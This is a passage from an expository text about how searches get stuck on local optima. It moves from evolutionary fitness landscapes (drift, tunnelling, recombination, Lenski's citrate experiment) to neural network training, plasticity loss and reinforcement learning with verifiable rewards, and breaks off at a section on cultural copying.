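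Suppose that three peaks score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3, and that 60, 30 and 10 percent of walks end on them. The average end point is 0.60 + 0.24 + 0.03 = 0.87, so R is 0.13. If the percentages were reversed, the average would be 0.10 + 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.52 and R would be 0.48, although the peaks are the same. An unweighted average of the three peak heights gives a shortfall of 0.30 in both cases.

A weakness of this measure is that it depends on where the scale's zero is. Adding 1 to every score in the first case would halve R to 0.065 without changing where any walk went. Comparisons of R between landscapes therefore make sense only if researchers set the zero in the same way and use the same rule for the walks.

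An antibody landscape shows why it helps to track where walks end as well as count peaks. Schulz and colleagues made all 1,024 combinations of changes at ten positions in an antibody against the coronavirus, and used yeast cells to measure how stably each variant folded. A change at position 53 altered the effects of nearly all the others and increased the number of peaks. Yet nearly all starting variants with this change could reach the best variant available to them, compared with very few of those without it. About half of those with the change reached it in most of their walks.

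This suggests that more peaks don't always make a search harder. Li and Zhang found that ruggedness was the main influence on success, but they studied model landscapes where ruggedness is spread evenly. In the antibody landscape it came largely from one position, and the extra peaks lay where they did little to block paths to higher fitness.

### Extra dimensions and neutral networks

Real genomes have far more positions than any of these experiments covered, and an extra position can open a path around a valley, as gene C did in the earlier example. An extra version of an existing gene can do the same. If the first gene had a third version, A′, that helped slightly by itself and also made B helpful, a population at ab could acquire A′, add B, and then replace A′ with A. Biologists call such a detour an extra-dimensional bypass.

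The importance of bypasses seems to vary between landscapes. They played little part in the DHFR landscape, where the shortest uphill route to a high peak took 6.65 steps on average, compared with 6.06 if no route had been blocked. At the TetR binding sites, uphill routes were about two steps longer than the direct distance. Protein landscapes can also make bypasses look more common than they are, because many treat every amino acid replacement as one step, although changing a single DNA letter can produce only some of those replacements.

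Large genomes also contain many variants with equal scores. A group of these variants connected by single changes is called a neutral network. A population can drift across the network without losing fitness, so it can try out the neighbours of the whole network instead of those of a single variant. RNA is the standard example, because many different RNA sequences fold into the same shape. Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026), in *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*, calculated how much neutral networks help if each shape has a random score. The House of Cards formula for a single variant still applies, but with neighbouring shapes in place of neighbouring variants. A network that borders ε other shapes is a peak with probability 1/(ε + 1), so one that borders 99 has a 1% chance of being a peak.

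In *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules*, Goldbach, Martin and Wagner (2026) computed a folded shape for all 16.8 million RNA sequences of length 12 and gave the shapes random fitness scores. Under the pairing rules of natural RNA, more than 80 percent of simulated populations found the highest peak. But such short molecules form only a few dozen shapes, so the search was much easier than looking for a good protein.

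More routes do not guarantee that a population will take a good one. On Rough Mount Fuji landscapes, adding options at each position increased the number of uphill paths to the highest peak, but it increased the number of paths to other places even more. The fraction of uphill paths that led to the highest peak therefore fell, according to Srivastava and colleagues. In simulations of RNA, a shape that many sequences produce could also take over a population because it appeared first, even when a fitter but rarer shape was within reach.

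Neutral networks can also hold a population back, because drifting across a very large one takes a long time. Srivastava and colleagues give an example from biomorphs, branching figures that a computer draws from numerical "genes". About 32 percent of simulated walks were still drifting across regions of equal fitness after a million steps. Such a region is usually called an entropic trap, although it slows a population rather than trapping it.

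### What the measured landscapes leave out

The walks in the table are all computer simulations based on fitness scores measured in experiments. The simulated populations usually change one mutation at a time, without any exchange of genes between individuals. Most walks start from random points, whereas a natural population starts from something that already works.

The experiments also cover very little of any genome. The DHFR study varied nine of the gene's 480 letters, and the whole *E. coli* genome has about 4.6 million. A population at a peak among those nine positions might still reach higher fitness through a change elsewhere in the gene, so measured landscapes may exaggerate trapping. But Papkou and colleagues chose three amino acids that often change when bacteria evolve resistance, so good solutions may have been unusually easy to find.

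Many of the scores measure a trait such as fluorescence or binding strength rather than fitness. A brighter fluorescent protein does not necessarily help a sea anemone reproduce, and tighter binding is not always better for a cell. Li and colleagues warn that a variant that does well in a simplified laboratory test may do badly in nature. TetR, for example, represses a gene for a pump that removes the antibiotic tetracycline from the cell. Running the pump burdens the cell, so strong repression helps when the drug is rare but not when it is always present.

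Even when fitness is measured as growth, the measurement applies to only one environment. The high DHFR peaks include variants with glutamate at position 27, threonine at position 26 or arginine at position 28. The first two changes also protect bacteria against a chemically modified form of trimethoprim, but the third does not. If doctors switched to the modified drug, populations that had adapted equally well to the old one could fare very differently, depending on which peak they had happened to reach.

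## How a population crosses to a better peak

Most of the simulated walks on measured landscapes ended at the first peak they reached. A real population can leave a peak because reproduction depends on luck as well as fitness. A slightly less fit mutant may have four young while its neighbours have one each, and if its descendants stay lucky, the mutation can spread to everyone. Biologists call such random changes in a mutation's frequency genetic drift, and say a mutation has fixed once the whole population carries it.

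Drift is stronger in small populations, for the same reason that ten coin tosses come up 70 percent heads far more often than a thousand do. For one new mutant among N individuals that carry a single copy of each gene, as bacteria do, Servajean and Bitbol (2022), in *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes*, give the probability of fixation as

P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

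where s is the mutation's effect on fitness, positive if it helps and negative if it harms. This is an approximation that works best for small effects and large populations. A mutation with no effect fixes with probability 1/N.

For a mutation that reduces fitness by 1 percent, s is −0.01. At N = 100, its chance of fixing is about 0.003, roughly a third of the chance for a mutation with no effect. At N = 1,000, it is about 4 × 10^−11, so the larger population is about 76 million times less likely to fix any given copy of the mutation. Only small populations therefore have a realistic chance of drifting through a shallow valley.

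Improvements can also disappear by chance. Even in a large population, a new mutation that raises fitness by 1 percent dies out about 98 percent of the time.

### Stochastic tunnelling

Large populations can also cross a valley without the harmful first mutation ever becoming common by itself. They constantly produce mutants that carry it, and most of these lineages soon die out. But if a descendant acquires the second mutation before its lineage dies out, it has crossed the valley, and its offspring can take over. Yoh Iwasa and colleagues named this process stochastic tunnelling in 2004.

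A short calculation gives its approximate rate. Suppose that each mutation occurs with probability μ per individual per generation, that the first one costs δ, and that the two together give an advantage s. The population produces Nμ new single mutants per generation. Each founds a line that shrinks on average by a fraction δ every generation, so over its whole existence the line contains

1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + … = 1/δ

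individuals on average. Each of them has a chance μ of producing a double mutant, which escapes early extinction with probability of about 2s. Multiplying these together gives

rate of tunnelling ≈ 2Nμ²s/δ

*The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) derives the same expression without the 2, because offspring numbers vary more in its model and more lines die out by chance.

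Drift fixes the harmful mutation at a rate of Nμ × P, so tunnelling becomes faster than drift once 2μs/δ exceeds P. The table shows the average wait, in generations, when the valley lowers fitness by 1 percent, the final gain is 10 percent and the mutation rate is one in a million.

| Population size | Wait for drift to fix the harmful mutation | Wait for tunnelling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 million | 500 million |
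| 350 | 155 million | 143 million |
| 1,000 | 24 trillion | 50 million |
| 100,000 | Effectively forever | 500,000 |

Populations switch from crossing by drift to crossing through double mutants at about 350 individuals, according to the formula in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*. Populations of a few hundred are the worst placed to cross, because they are too large to drift across easily and too small to produce many double mutants.

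The rate formula fails when the first mutation is almost harmless. Weissman and colleagues put the threshold at a fitness reduction of about 2√(μs), which is 0.06 percent in this example. Below that, most crossings come from the few mutant lines that survive for a long time by chance. A line survives for T generations with a probability of about 1/T, but one that does grows to about T individuals and provides about T² chances for the second mutation to occur.

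This makes wide valleys easier to cross than one might expect, as long as they are very shallow. In a large enough population, needing three mutations instead of two makes crossing only about 18 times less likely if the intermediates are neutral, but about 10,000 times less likely if each intermediate reduces fitness by 1 percent.

These calculations treat one valley at a time. On landscapes with many peaks, population size has a less regular effect. Srivastava and colleagues describe simulations on a measured fitness landscape of the mould *Aspergillus niger*. Evolution first became more predictable as population size increased, because the best mutations usually outcompeted the others, but it became less predictable again in still larger populations, because so many different double mutants appeared. In another simulation, populations tunnelled from peak to peak with longer and longer waits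 between crossings, so each tenfold increase in time produced roughly the same gain in fitness.

### Population size as temperature

Engineers had a similar idea for getting search programs off low peaks. In simulated annealing, which Scott Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 1983, the program accepts every improvement, and it accepts a change that lowers the score by Δ with probability

e^(−Δ/T)

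T is a setting called temperature, by analogy with metal, which forms a more regular structure when it cools slowly. In the first example of a trapped search, the smallest loss from any step away from ab is 0.04. The program takes that step 37 percent of the time at T = 0.04, but only 0.005 percent of the time at T = 0.004. Programmers start with a high temperature so that the search can explore widely, then lower it gradually so that the search settles on a good solution.

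Population size does something similar. In simulated annealing, a move up is e^(Δ/T) times as likely to succeed as the same move back down. For a population, the corresponding ratio is the fixation probability for s divided by the one for −s, which works out as

e^(2(N − 1)s)

The two expressions match if T = 1/(2(N − 1)), so a larger population behaves like a colder search.

In *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, Sella and Hirsh (2005) used this analogy to calculate the share of time a population spends at each genotype in the long run. If mutations are rare and equally likely in every direction, the time a population of N individuals spends at a genotype is proportional to the genotype's fitness raised to the power 2(N − 1). With 11 individuals the power is 20, and on the example landscape the population spends 79 percent of its time at AB and 12 percent at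 ab. With 101 individuals it spends practically all its time at AB.

But the larger population takes much longer to get there. A new aB mutant has about a 6 percent chance of fixing in a population of 11 at ab, and about a 0.003 percent chance in a population of 101. The long-run distribution is therefore a poor guide to what a large population will achieve in a realistic time.

A population can also spend most of its time at worse genotypes because there are more of them. If one genotype is 1 percent fitter than another, a population of 51 spends 2.7 times as long at the fitter one. But if there are three worse genotypes for every better one, the population still spends most of its time at the worse ones. Sella and Hirsh express this balance between fitness and numbers as "free fitness", after free energy in physics. They also found that helpful and harmful mutations fix equally often in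 the long run, so a population can keep changing without getting any fitter.

*A universal scaling law determines time reversibility and steady state of substitutions* (Manhart, Haldane and Morozov, 2012) shows that a distribution of this form holds for a wide class of population models. But a population differs from simulated annealing because it loses most of its improvements and nothing lowers its temperature on a schedule. The calculation also assumes that mutations are too rare for tunnelling, a process that lets large populations cross valleys that a search at low temperature could not. *Thermodynamics of Evolution and the Origin of Life* (2021) adds that randomness comes from changes in the environment as well as from population size. Researchers have also compared the noise in gradient descent to temperature.

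### Wright's shifting balance

Wright thought that a species could get the benefits of both small and large populations. In his shifting balance theory, a species consists of many small, partly isolated groups. Drift carries one group into a valley, and selection then takes it up a higher peak. The successful group sends out more migrants, which spread its better combination of genes to the other groups.

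In the table, a single population of 1,000 takes about 50 million generations to cross the valley. If the same individuals live in ten groups of 100, one group will fix the harmful mutation in about 300,000 generations. *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* found that division can speed up valley crossing in populations like this, where equal groups swap individuals at random.

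But the group in the valley needs about 50,000 more generations to acquire the second mutation. Meanwhile, every migrant brings back the original type, which is fitter than the group's. If migrants arrive more often than about once in a thousand generations, the group is more likely to return to its old peak than to finish the crossing.

Jerry Coyne, Nick Barton and Michael Turelli made a broader case against the theory in 1997. They accepted that drift can sometimes move a population between peaks, but argued that the full process works only under narrow conditions. Groups must be isolated enough to drift apart but connected enough for the better combination to spread. They also found little evidence of adaptations in nature that required the process, and argued that ordinary selection in large populations explains most adaptation at least as well. Michael Wade and Charles Goodnight defended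 Wright the following year, partly with experiments in which selection among groups of flour beetles had large effects. Those experiments show that such selection can work, but not that wild species have changed peaks this way, so the lack of natural examples remains a serious problem for the theory.

Drift can also help a population before it reaches any peak. Servajean and Bitbol started populations at random points on model landscapes and recorded the height of the first peak they reached. On NK landscapes with 20 parts, each depending on one other, very large populations reached higher first peaks on average than a population of one, which wanders at random. The best intermediate size beat very large populations by more than 70 percent of the margin by which they beat a population of one. Large populations favour bigger improvements, which usually helps, but they miss routes that include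 a slightly harmful step.

This result appeared on landscapes with sparse peaks, where the best population size was modest. But on very rugged model landscapes, larger populations always did better, and only two of eight measured landscapes had a notable maximum at an intermediate population size. Small populations also produce fewer mutations, so they take more generations to reach their first peak.

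Servajean, Alexandre and Bitbol (2024), in *Impact of complex spatial population structure on early and long-term adaptation*, extended the work to divided populations. One of their models has a central group that exchanges migrants with several outlying ones. If migration is equal in both directions, the division barely affects a mutation's chance of spreading. If the centre sends out many more migrants than it receives, its migrants keep replacing the members of the outlying groups, and helpful mutations that arise there usually disappear.

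Populations with this handicap reached higher first peaks on most of the landscapes. The handicap hindered slightly helpful mutations more than very helpful ones, so the population more often took the largest available step, which tended to lead to a higher peak. But these populations took longer to reach their first peak, and their average fitness in the long run was lower. The effect also disappeared when the groups were large. Wright was therefore right that dividing a population can help its search, but much of the benefit here comes from better selection among uphill steps, which is not the mechanism he had in mind.

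### What recombination does

All these calculations assume that each individual inherits its genes from one parent. Under that assumption, when two helpful mutations arise in different individuals, their descendants compete and one of the mutations usually disappears, unless it arises again in the winning line. Recombination mixes genes from two parents, so a single descendant can inherit both mutations. It can also inherit two mutations that are harmful separately but helpful together, which takes it straight across a valley.

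Recombination can then break up the combination it has just made. When AB first appears among ab individuals, nearly all its mates are ab. If a fraction r of the offspring inherit a mixture of the two parents' versions, the number of AB individuals changes each generation by a factor of

1.10 × (1 − r)

AB can spread only if the recombination rate, r, is below about 9 percent. For genes on different chromosomes r is 50 percent, so the number of AB individuals falls by 45 percent per generation even though AB is the fittest type. The last stage of Wright's theory faces the same difficulty, because migrants that carry a better combination have to mate with residents that lack it.

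Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010), in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations*, found the same threshold in a full analysis. Recombination speeds up the crossing by up to several orders of magnitude when its rate r is low, but slows it once r exceeds roughly the advantage of the final combination. If r is high and the single mutations are clearly harmful, the wait grows exponentially with population size, so a large population effectively never crosses.

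The arrangement of genes on the chromosomes therefore matters. If genes that depend on one another sit close together, offspring usually inherit them as a block, and recombination can produce new combinations of blocks without breaking them up. Srivastava and colleagues report that this can greatly speed up adaptation on a rugged landscape. Theory predicts that recombining populations without this arrangement are more likely to stall on local peaks, although a changing environment can help them escape.

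### When earlier mutations open a route

Another mutation can remove a valley, as gene C did in the three-gene example. Li and colleagues describe a real case from the receptor for the hormone cortisol. Researchers reconstructed the receptor's ancient forms and found that one of the changes that made it specific to cortisol was tolerable only after an earlier, "permissive" mutation.

The best-known experimental case comes from *E. coli*. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations from almost identical bacteria. Every day he and his colleagues moved 1 percent of each population into fresh liquid that contained a little glucose and a lot of citrate. *E. coli* normally cannot take up citrate when oxygen is present, so most of the food went unused. After about 31,500 generations, one population began to use the citrate.

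Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski considered two explanations in 2008. The ability to use citrate might have needed a single, extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time. Or it might have needed a more ordinary mutation that worked only in bacteria that already carried certain other mutations. Lenski's laboratory had frozen samples throughout the experiment, so the researchers could restart evolution from different stages and see when citrate use appeared again.

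Researchers found no cells that could use citrate among 8.4 trillion of the original ancestor, or among another 9 trillion descended from bacteria of the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later generations evolved the ability significantly more often, though still rarely. This suggests that by about generation 20,000, at least one earlier mutation had made the ability more likely to evolve.

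Genome sequencing later identified the mutation that switched on citrate use. A short stretch of DNA had been copied next to itself, which placed the gene for a citrate transporter beside a switch that is active when oxygen is present. The first citrate users grew only slightly better than their relatives, and further mutations strengthened this ability.

Weissman and colleagues mentioned in 2009 that evolving citrate use might require crossing a valley or a plateau. In 2018 Dacia Leon and colleagues inserted the switching mutation into bacteria from many stages of the experiment and found that it was already slightly helpful in the original ancestor, so no valley or plateau blocked it at the start. But other mutations improved growth on glucose by much more, and bacteria that carried them would have outcompeted any early citrate user. Changes in some later bacteria made the switching mutation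 harmful. Further mutations made it helpful again, and by then improvements on glucose were coming more slowly, so a weak citrate user had a better chance of surviving.

The long delay also depended on the daily supply of glucose. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues grew *E. coli* under conditions that directly favored citrate use, and repeatedly obtained citrate users within about 100 generations. Lenski's other eleven populations had not evolved the ability after 30 years, but they kept getting better at growing on glucose, so they were not stuck on a peak either.

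## When neural network training stops improving

Gradient descent can stop at a local optimum, and for years many researchers expected this to be the main obstacle to training large networks. They call this optimum a local minimum rather than a peak because lower loss is better.

The fear had some basis. If a network had a single weight and its loss rose and fell at random as that weight changed, the loss curve would have many dips, and training would end in the nearest one. Networks with millions of weights seemed likely to have far more dips.

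### Most flat points have a way down

Gradient descent stops only where the slope is zero for every weight. Some of these flat points are local minima, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Others are saddle points, where it curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, like the middle of a horse's saddle. If each direction were equally likely to curve either way, about one in a thousand flat points would be a local minimum with ten directions, and about one in 10^30 with a hundred. Fisher had made much the same argument against Wright.

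Real directions are not independent of one another, as coin tosses are. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) drew on physics calculations about random landscapes with many dimensions. On these landscapes, flat points with a high loss almost always have many directions in which the loss falls, and nearly all the true local minima have a loss close to the lowest possible. How good the minima are matters more than how many there are, because a search can safely stop at any of them if they are all good.

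Dauphin and colleagues then collected flat points from a small network trained on shrunken pictures of digits and objects. The higher the loss at a flat point, the larger the share of directions in which the loss fell, as the physics predicted. The network had only one hidden layer, so the result was at best suggestive about large networks.

A saddle can still delay training for a long time. Suppose one direction leads down from the saddle, and training starts a millionth of a unit away from the flat point. With a step size of 0.1 and a downward curvature of 1, each step multiplies the distance by 1.1, so the network is one unit away after 145 steps. With a curvature of 0.001, getting that far takes about 138,000 steps. An engineer who gave up after 50,000 steps would probably mistake this slow escape for a local minimum.

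Such delays can occur when two hidden units compute nearly the same function. They receive nearly the same correction at each step, so they stay alike until the small difference between them grows large enough for them to compute different functions.

### Low-loss paths between solutions

In 2018 two research groups, one led by Timur Garipov and the other by Felix Draxler, further weakened the case for isolated local minima. They trained networks from different random starting points and found curved paths between the trained networks along which the loss stayed low, although it usually rises steeply on the straight line between them. This property is called mode connectivity.

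The straight line fails partly because two networks can do the same job with their units in a different order. If one network detects stripes with its first unit and spots with its second, and the other does the reverse, a network halfway between them has two units that each half-detect both.

This finding is now established, and recent work mostly extends it. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports that in networks that solve physics equations, too, the straight line between solutions crosses a barrier while a curved path stays flat. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) joined two networks trained on addition modulo 97 by a path on which accuracy never fell below 99.85 percent. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) found low-loss paths between solutions trained with AdamW and Muon, two variants of gradient descent.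 The internal structure of the weights changes markedly along these paths, but not along paths between two solutions from the same method.

*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) attributes the paths to redundancy. A large network has more weights than it needs, which lets many different settings compute the same function. These settings can form continuous regions instead of separate points. Redundancy makes a path likely but doesn't guarantee one in any particular case. *Model Merging* (2026) also notes that nobody has a general theorem for arbitrary deep networks.

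These paths join solutions of similar quality, so they don't rule out a much better solution elsewhere. If the training loss is already close to zero, no other solution can have a much lower loss, so the search is not trapped. A large language model's loss never gets near zero because text is partly unpredictable, and nobody knows how much lower the best possible weights would bring it.

### Batch noise as temperature

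Although the paths exist, training hardly ever follows them. The likely reason is randomness. Engineers usually estimate the slope from a small random batch of examples, because using all of them at every step would be too expensive. The variance of the resulting error is inversely proportional to the batch size. Each step multiplies the error by the learning rate, which sets the step size, so the random movement per step has a variance proportional to

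(learning rate)² / batch size

Halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps needed to cover the same ground. The randomness that builds up on the way is therefore proportional to

learning rate / batch size

This ratio acts roughly like a temperature. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves it unchanged, while cutting only the batch size from 256 examples to 64 quadruples it. Engineers usually lower the learning rate as training proceeds, much as simulated annealing lowers its temperature.

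Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, tested what this noise does on a low-loss path. They trained image classifiers from different starting points, joined the trained networks by paths and measured the curvature along the way. The loss in the middle was no higher than at the ends, but the curvature was higher, so the low-loss region was narrower there. They then placed networks partway along a path and continued training, moving them back onto the path every 15 steps. The networks drifted to the nearest end even though the loss rose slightly as they went, and they drifted faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates.

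The drift occurs because random sideways kicks raise the loss more where the region is narrow. In a simple model of a jostled particle in a trough, each sideways direction multiplies the time the particle spends at a point along the trough by a factor proportional to 1/√curvature. With one such direction, a 10 percent rise in curvature reduces that time by about 5 percent. The same rise in each of 1,000 directions reduces it by a factor of about 5 × 10^20. Sella and Hirsh's populations similarly spent most of their time at worse genotypes because there were more of them.

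Networks held at the ends of such a path fit the definition of a trapped search, because slightly better weights exist under the same loss but noisy training moves the networks away from them. However, the differences in loss are small, and the noise itself is the trap, so lowering the temperature weakens it.

The comparison with temperature is only approximate. Heat jostles a particle equally in all directions, whereas batch noise varies with direction and local curvature. Batch noise also doesn't exactly follow a bell curve, and it isn't fully independent from one batch to the next. It disappears at weights that fit every example perfectly, because every batch then gives a slope of zero. The ratio also means different things for different training methods. Di Carlo and colleagues found that Adam, a widely used method that adjusts each weight's step size, responds more strongly to changes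 in curvature than plain gradient descent does.

### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Unlike in the earlier examples, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) kept changing the training data in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They paired up 1,000 categories of photographs to make a long series of tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each task, they trained a network on 1,200 images, tested it on 200 new ones and kept its weights for the next task. The tasks did not get harder on average, so a fall in accuracy on later tasks meant that the network was learning less well.

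On early tasks, the networks got up to 88 percent of the test images right. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear model, which has no hidden layers, and with some learning rates they did worse. The researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting because the networks did badly on new material they had just studied.

In a second experiment, an 18-layer network learned to recognise five categories of image, then ten, and so on up to 100. At each stage the researchers compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same images. The incrementally trained network was more accurate at first, fell behind after 40 categories and ended up 5 percent less accurate.

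The third experiment used a simulated ant that earned a reward for moving forwards. Its performance got worse when the floor's friction changed every 2 million steps. With constant friction, the ant improved for about 3 million steps before its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every trial.

The ant on the unchanging floor is the clearest example of trapped search in this group. It had walked better earlier under the same reward, so a better solution existed, but further training did not recover it. The image experiments are harder to classify because they measured accuracy on new images, which can fall even when a network fits its training images as well as ever.

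Dohare and colleagues found three changes inside networks that were losing plasticity:

- **Dead units.** A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If that happens for every example, the slope for its incoming weights is also zero, and gradient descent can't revive it. Up to a quarter of the units died in a series of 800 tasks with scrambled images of digits.
- **Larger weights.** The average size of the weights kept growing, which tends to slow learning.
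- **Redundancy.** More and more units duplicated one another, so each new task began with less variety to build on.

These three changes do not fully explain the problem. Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training, made the problem worse without noticeably worsening any of the three.

The most effective remedy was continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting units that the network hardly uses. It rates each unit by the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. Every so often, it gives the lowest-rated unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the reset does not disturb what the network already does. It then protects the unit from another reset for a while. In the experiment with 100 categories, resetting one unit in a layer of 512 about every 200 steps eliminated the loss of plasticity.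 Combined with a small penalty on large weights, the method also kept the ant improving. The penalty alone helped in many cases, but less reliably. Resetting units adds new random variation, which mutation supplies in biology and gradient descent lacks after its random start.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the same problem in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of each, and then began again. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy on Vietnamese to see how quickly it learned. Practice with other languages helped most models at first, but models of every size eventually began to learn Vietnamese more slowly. The number of language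 blocks before this decline began was roughly

1.3 × 10^−5 × (number of weights)^0.827

Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. The formula predicts that a model with a billion weights will start to decline after 1.8 trillion tokens. This fits a 2025 report by Jacob Springer and colleagues that models of about that size became harder to adapt after training on more than 2 trillion tokens. The prediction for much larger models is an extrapolation. The decline also appeared in the three smallest models when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so it does not require sudden changes of task.

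The cause of the lost plasticity is less clear than in the earlier experiments. In the 53-million-weight model, more than 95 percent of the units in one layer became nearly inactive. The 12-million-weight model lost more plasticity, but its share of inactive units stopped rising early. All the models were already trained with a penalty on large weights, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did not test whether resetting units would help.

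These language models learned slowly, but the experiment does not show that they were trapped. The researchers gave each model a fixed amount of Vietnamese to learn from and compared its results with its own earlier ones. A model that learns more slowly than it used to may still learn Vietnamese faster than a new one.

### Learning only from one's own answers

Many language models go through a later stage of training called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a problem in mathematics or programming, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. In a popular version called GRPO, the push that each answer receives is proportional to

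(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one answer out of eight is correct, it gets a push of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every push is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the hardest problems therefore teach the model nothing. When a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem, 92 percent of its groups of eight contain no correct answer.

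A group of eight correct answers has no effect either. Selection needs variation, so it can't act on this group any more than on a population in which every member is ab. This kind of training tends to use variation up. The usual measure of variation here is entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and zero when it is certain of one.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, tracked entropy in 11 models with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion weights. In runs of 2,400 steps, the first 200 steps brought 76 percent of the improvement and 73 percent of the fall in entropy. By step 800 both figures were above 90 percent. Test performance R followed the entropy H closely:

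R = −a × e^H + b

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model and its training data, and e^H is roughly the number of options the model is still choosing between. When that number falls from two to one, performance rises by a and reaches its ceiling, b − a.

Entropy falls because the answers that earn rewards are mostly ones the model was already likely to give. Rewarding a rare answer would raise entropy, but the model seldom produces one. Low entropy is not always a problem, since a model that was always right could also be certain. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the models with the most severe entropy collapse were also the worst calibrated, meaning their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

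The ceiling in the formula applies only if engineers do nothing to maintain entropy. Cui and colleagues limited the updates on the small share of tokens that reduced entropy most. According to verl's *Recipe*, a guide from a software library for this kind of training, their method beat GRPO by 2.0 percent on average in a model with 7 billion weights and by 6.4 percent in one with 32 billion. The ordinary runs had therefore probably stopped short of solutions that the same models could reach. Because every answer keeps some tiny probability, those runs could in principle have found the solutions eventually, but in practice they were trapped, much as a large population is when its chance of drifting across a valley is one in billions.

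### Does this training teach anything new?

To find out whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable, researchers use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving a problem is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model, before reinforcement learning, solves problem A 30 percent of the time and problem B 2 percent of the time. Training raises A to 90 percent but reduces B to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16 to 45 percent. With seven or more attempts per problem, the base model does better, and with 256 it almost always solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only A.

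Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this reversal in several families of models, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percent more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in another benchmark. Of the 25 that the base model had solved, 24 had at least one correct answer based on valid reasoning. The researchers concluded that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but often makes it lose some of the rarer ones.

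Training rewards single attempts, and the model improved on those even though its pass@256 fell. The search would be trapped only if the lost solutions could have led to a higher single-attempt score later.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached a more optimistic conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on a broad mixture of tasks, including logic puzzles, and took measures to keep its entropy from collapsing. The trained model solved some tasks that the base model had failed at every attempt. The gains were largest where the base model was weakest, but on some mathematics benchmarks pass@k still stagnated or fell.

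The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. Yue and colleagues mostly tested shorter training runs, on subjects in which the base models were already fairly capable. Also, a model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will fail 256 times in a row 77 percent of the time, so failing every attempt does not mean a model has no chance of success. Long training may have found such rare successes and made them more frequent. That would help anyone who uses the model, whether or not it counts as a new ability.

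*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that the losses are concentrated on problems the base model rarely solves. Correct answers to these problems are too rare to appear reliably in the training groups. Keeping the model close to its original behaviour on these problems, while training normally on the rest, preserved the rare solutions.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) goes further and argues that every gain on single attempts comes with a loss at large k. In its mathematical model, a language model has a fixed set of strategies, and training increases the share of successful ones exponentially. Natural selection without mutation changes the shares of existing types in the same way. The weakness of this argument is that the mathematical model includes every strategy from the start, so it cannot represent the discovery of a new one, which is what the dispute is about.

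Cai and colleagues tried supplying the missing strategies from a teacher model. They had five models, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, attempt every training problem 256 times to find problems at the edge of the models' ability. Before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning, the models studied the teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points compared with the base models, while the version with worked solutions raised it by 9.8.

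Ordinary training is slow on problems that a model occasionally solves, because most groups of answers have no effect. On problems that it practically never solves, the search is trapped for any realistic amount of training, even though there is no valley to cross. Every answer within reach scores zero, so the reward gives no direction for improvement. Training the model to copy a few solutions can bring it to a point where the reward starts to vary.

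## When copying locks in a cultural practice

A language model that learns only from its own rewarded answers gradually loses variety in what it produces. People can lose variety in their methods in a similar way by copying one another. If every farmer in a district copies the neighbour with the best harvest, a good method spreads to every field within a few seasons. The methods it replaces disappear, including any that would have become better than it with more work or would have combined well with it.

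Researchers describe a trade-off between exploration, which means trying uncertain options, and exploitation, which means using the best option known. Copying the most successful person is exploitation. It usually benefits the person who does it, but if everyone does it, the group has only one practice left to improve.

### Two lines of discovery

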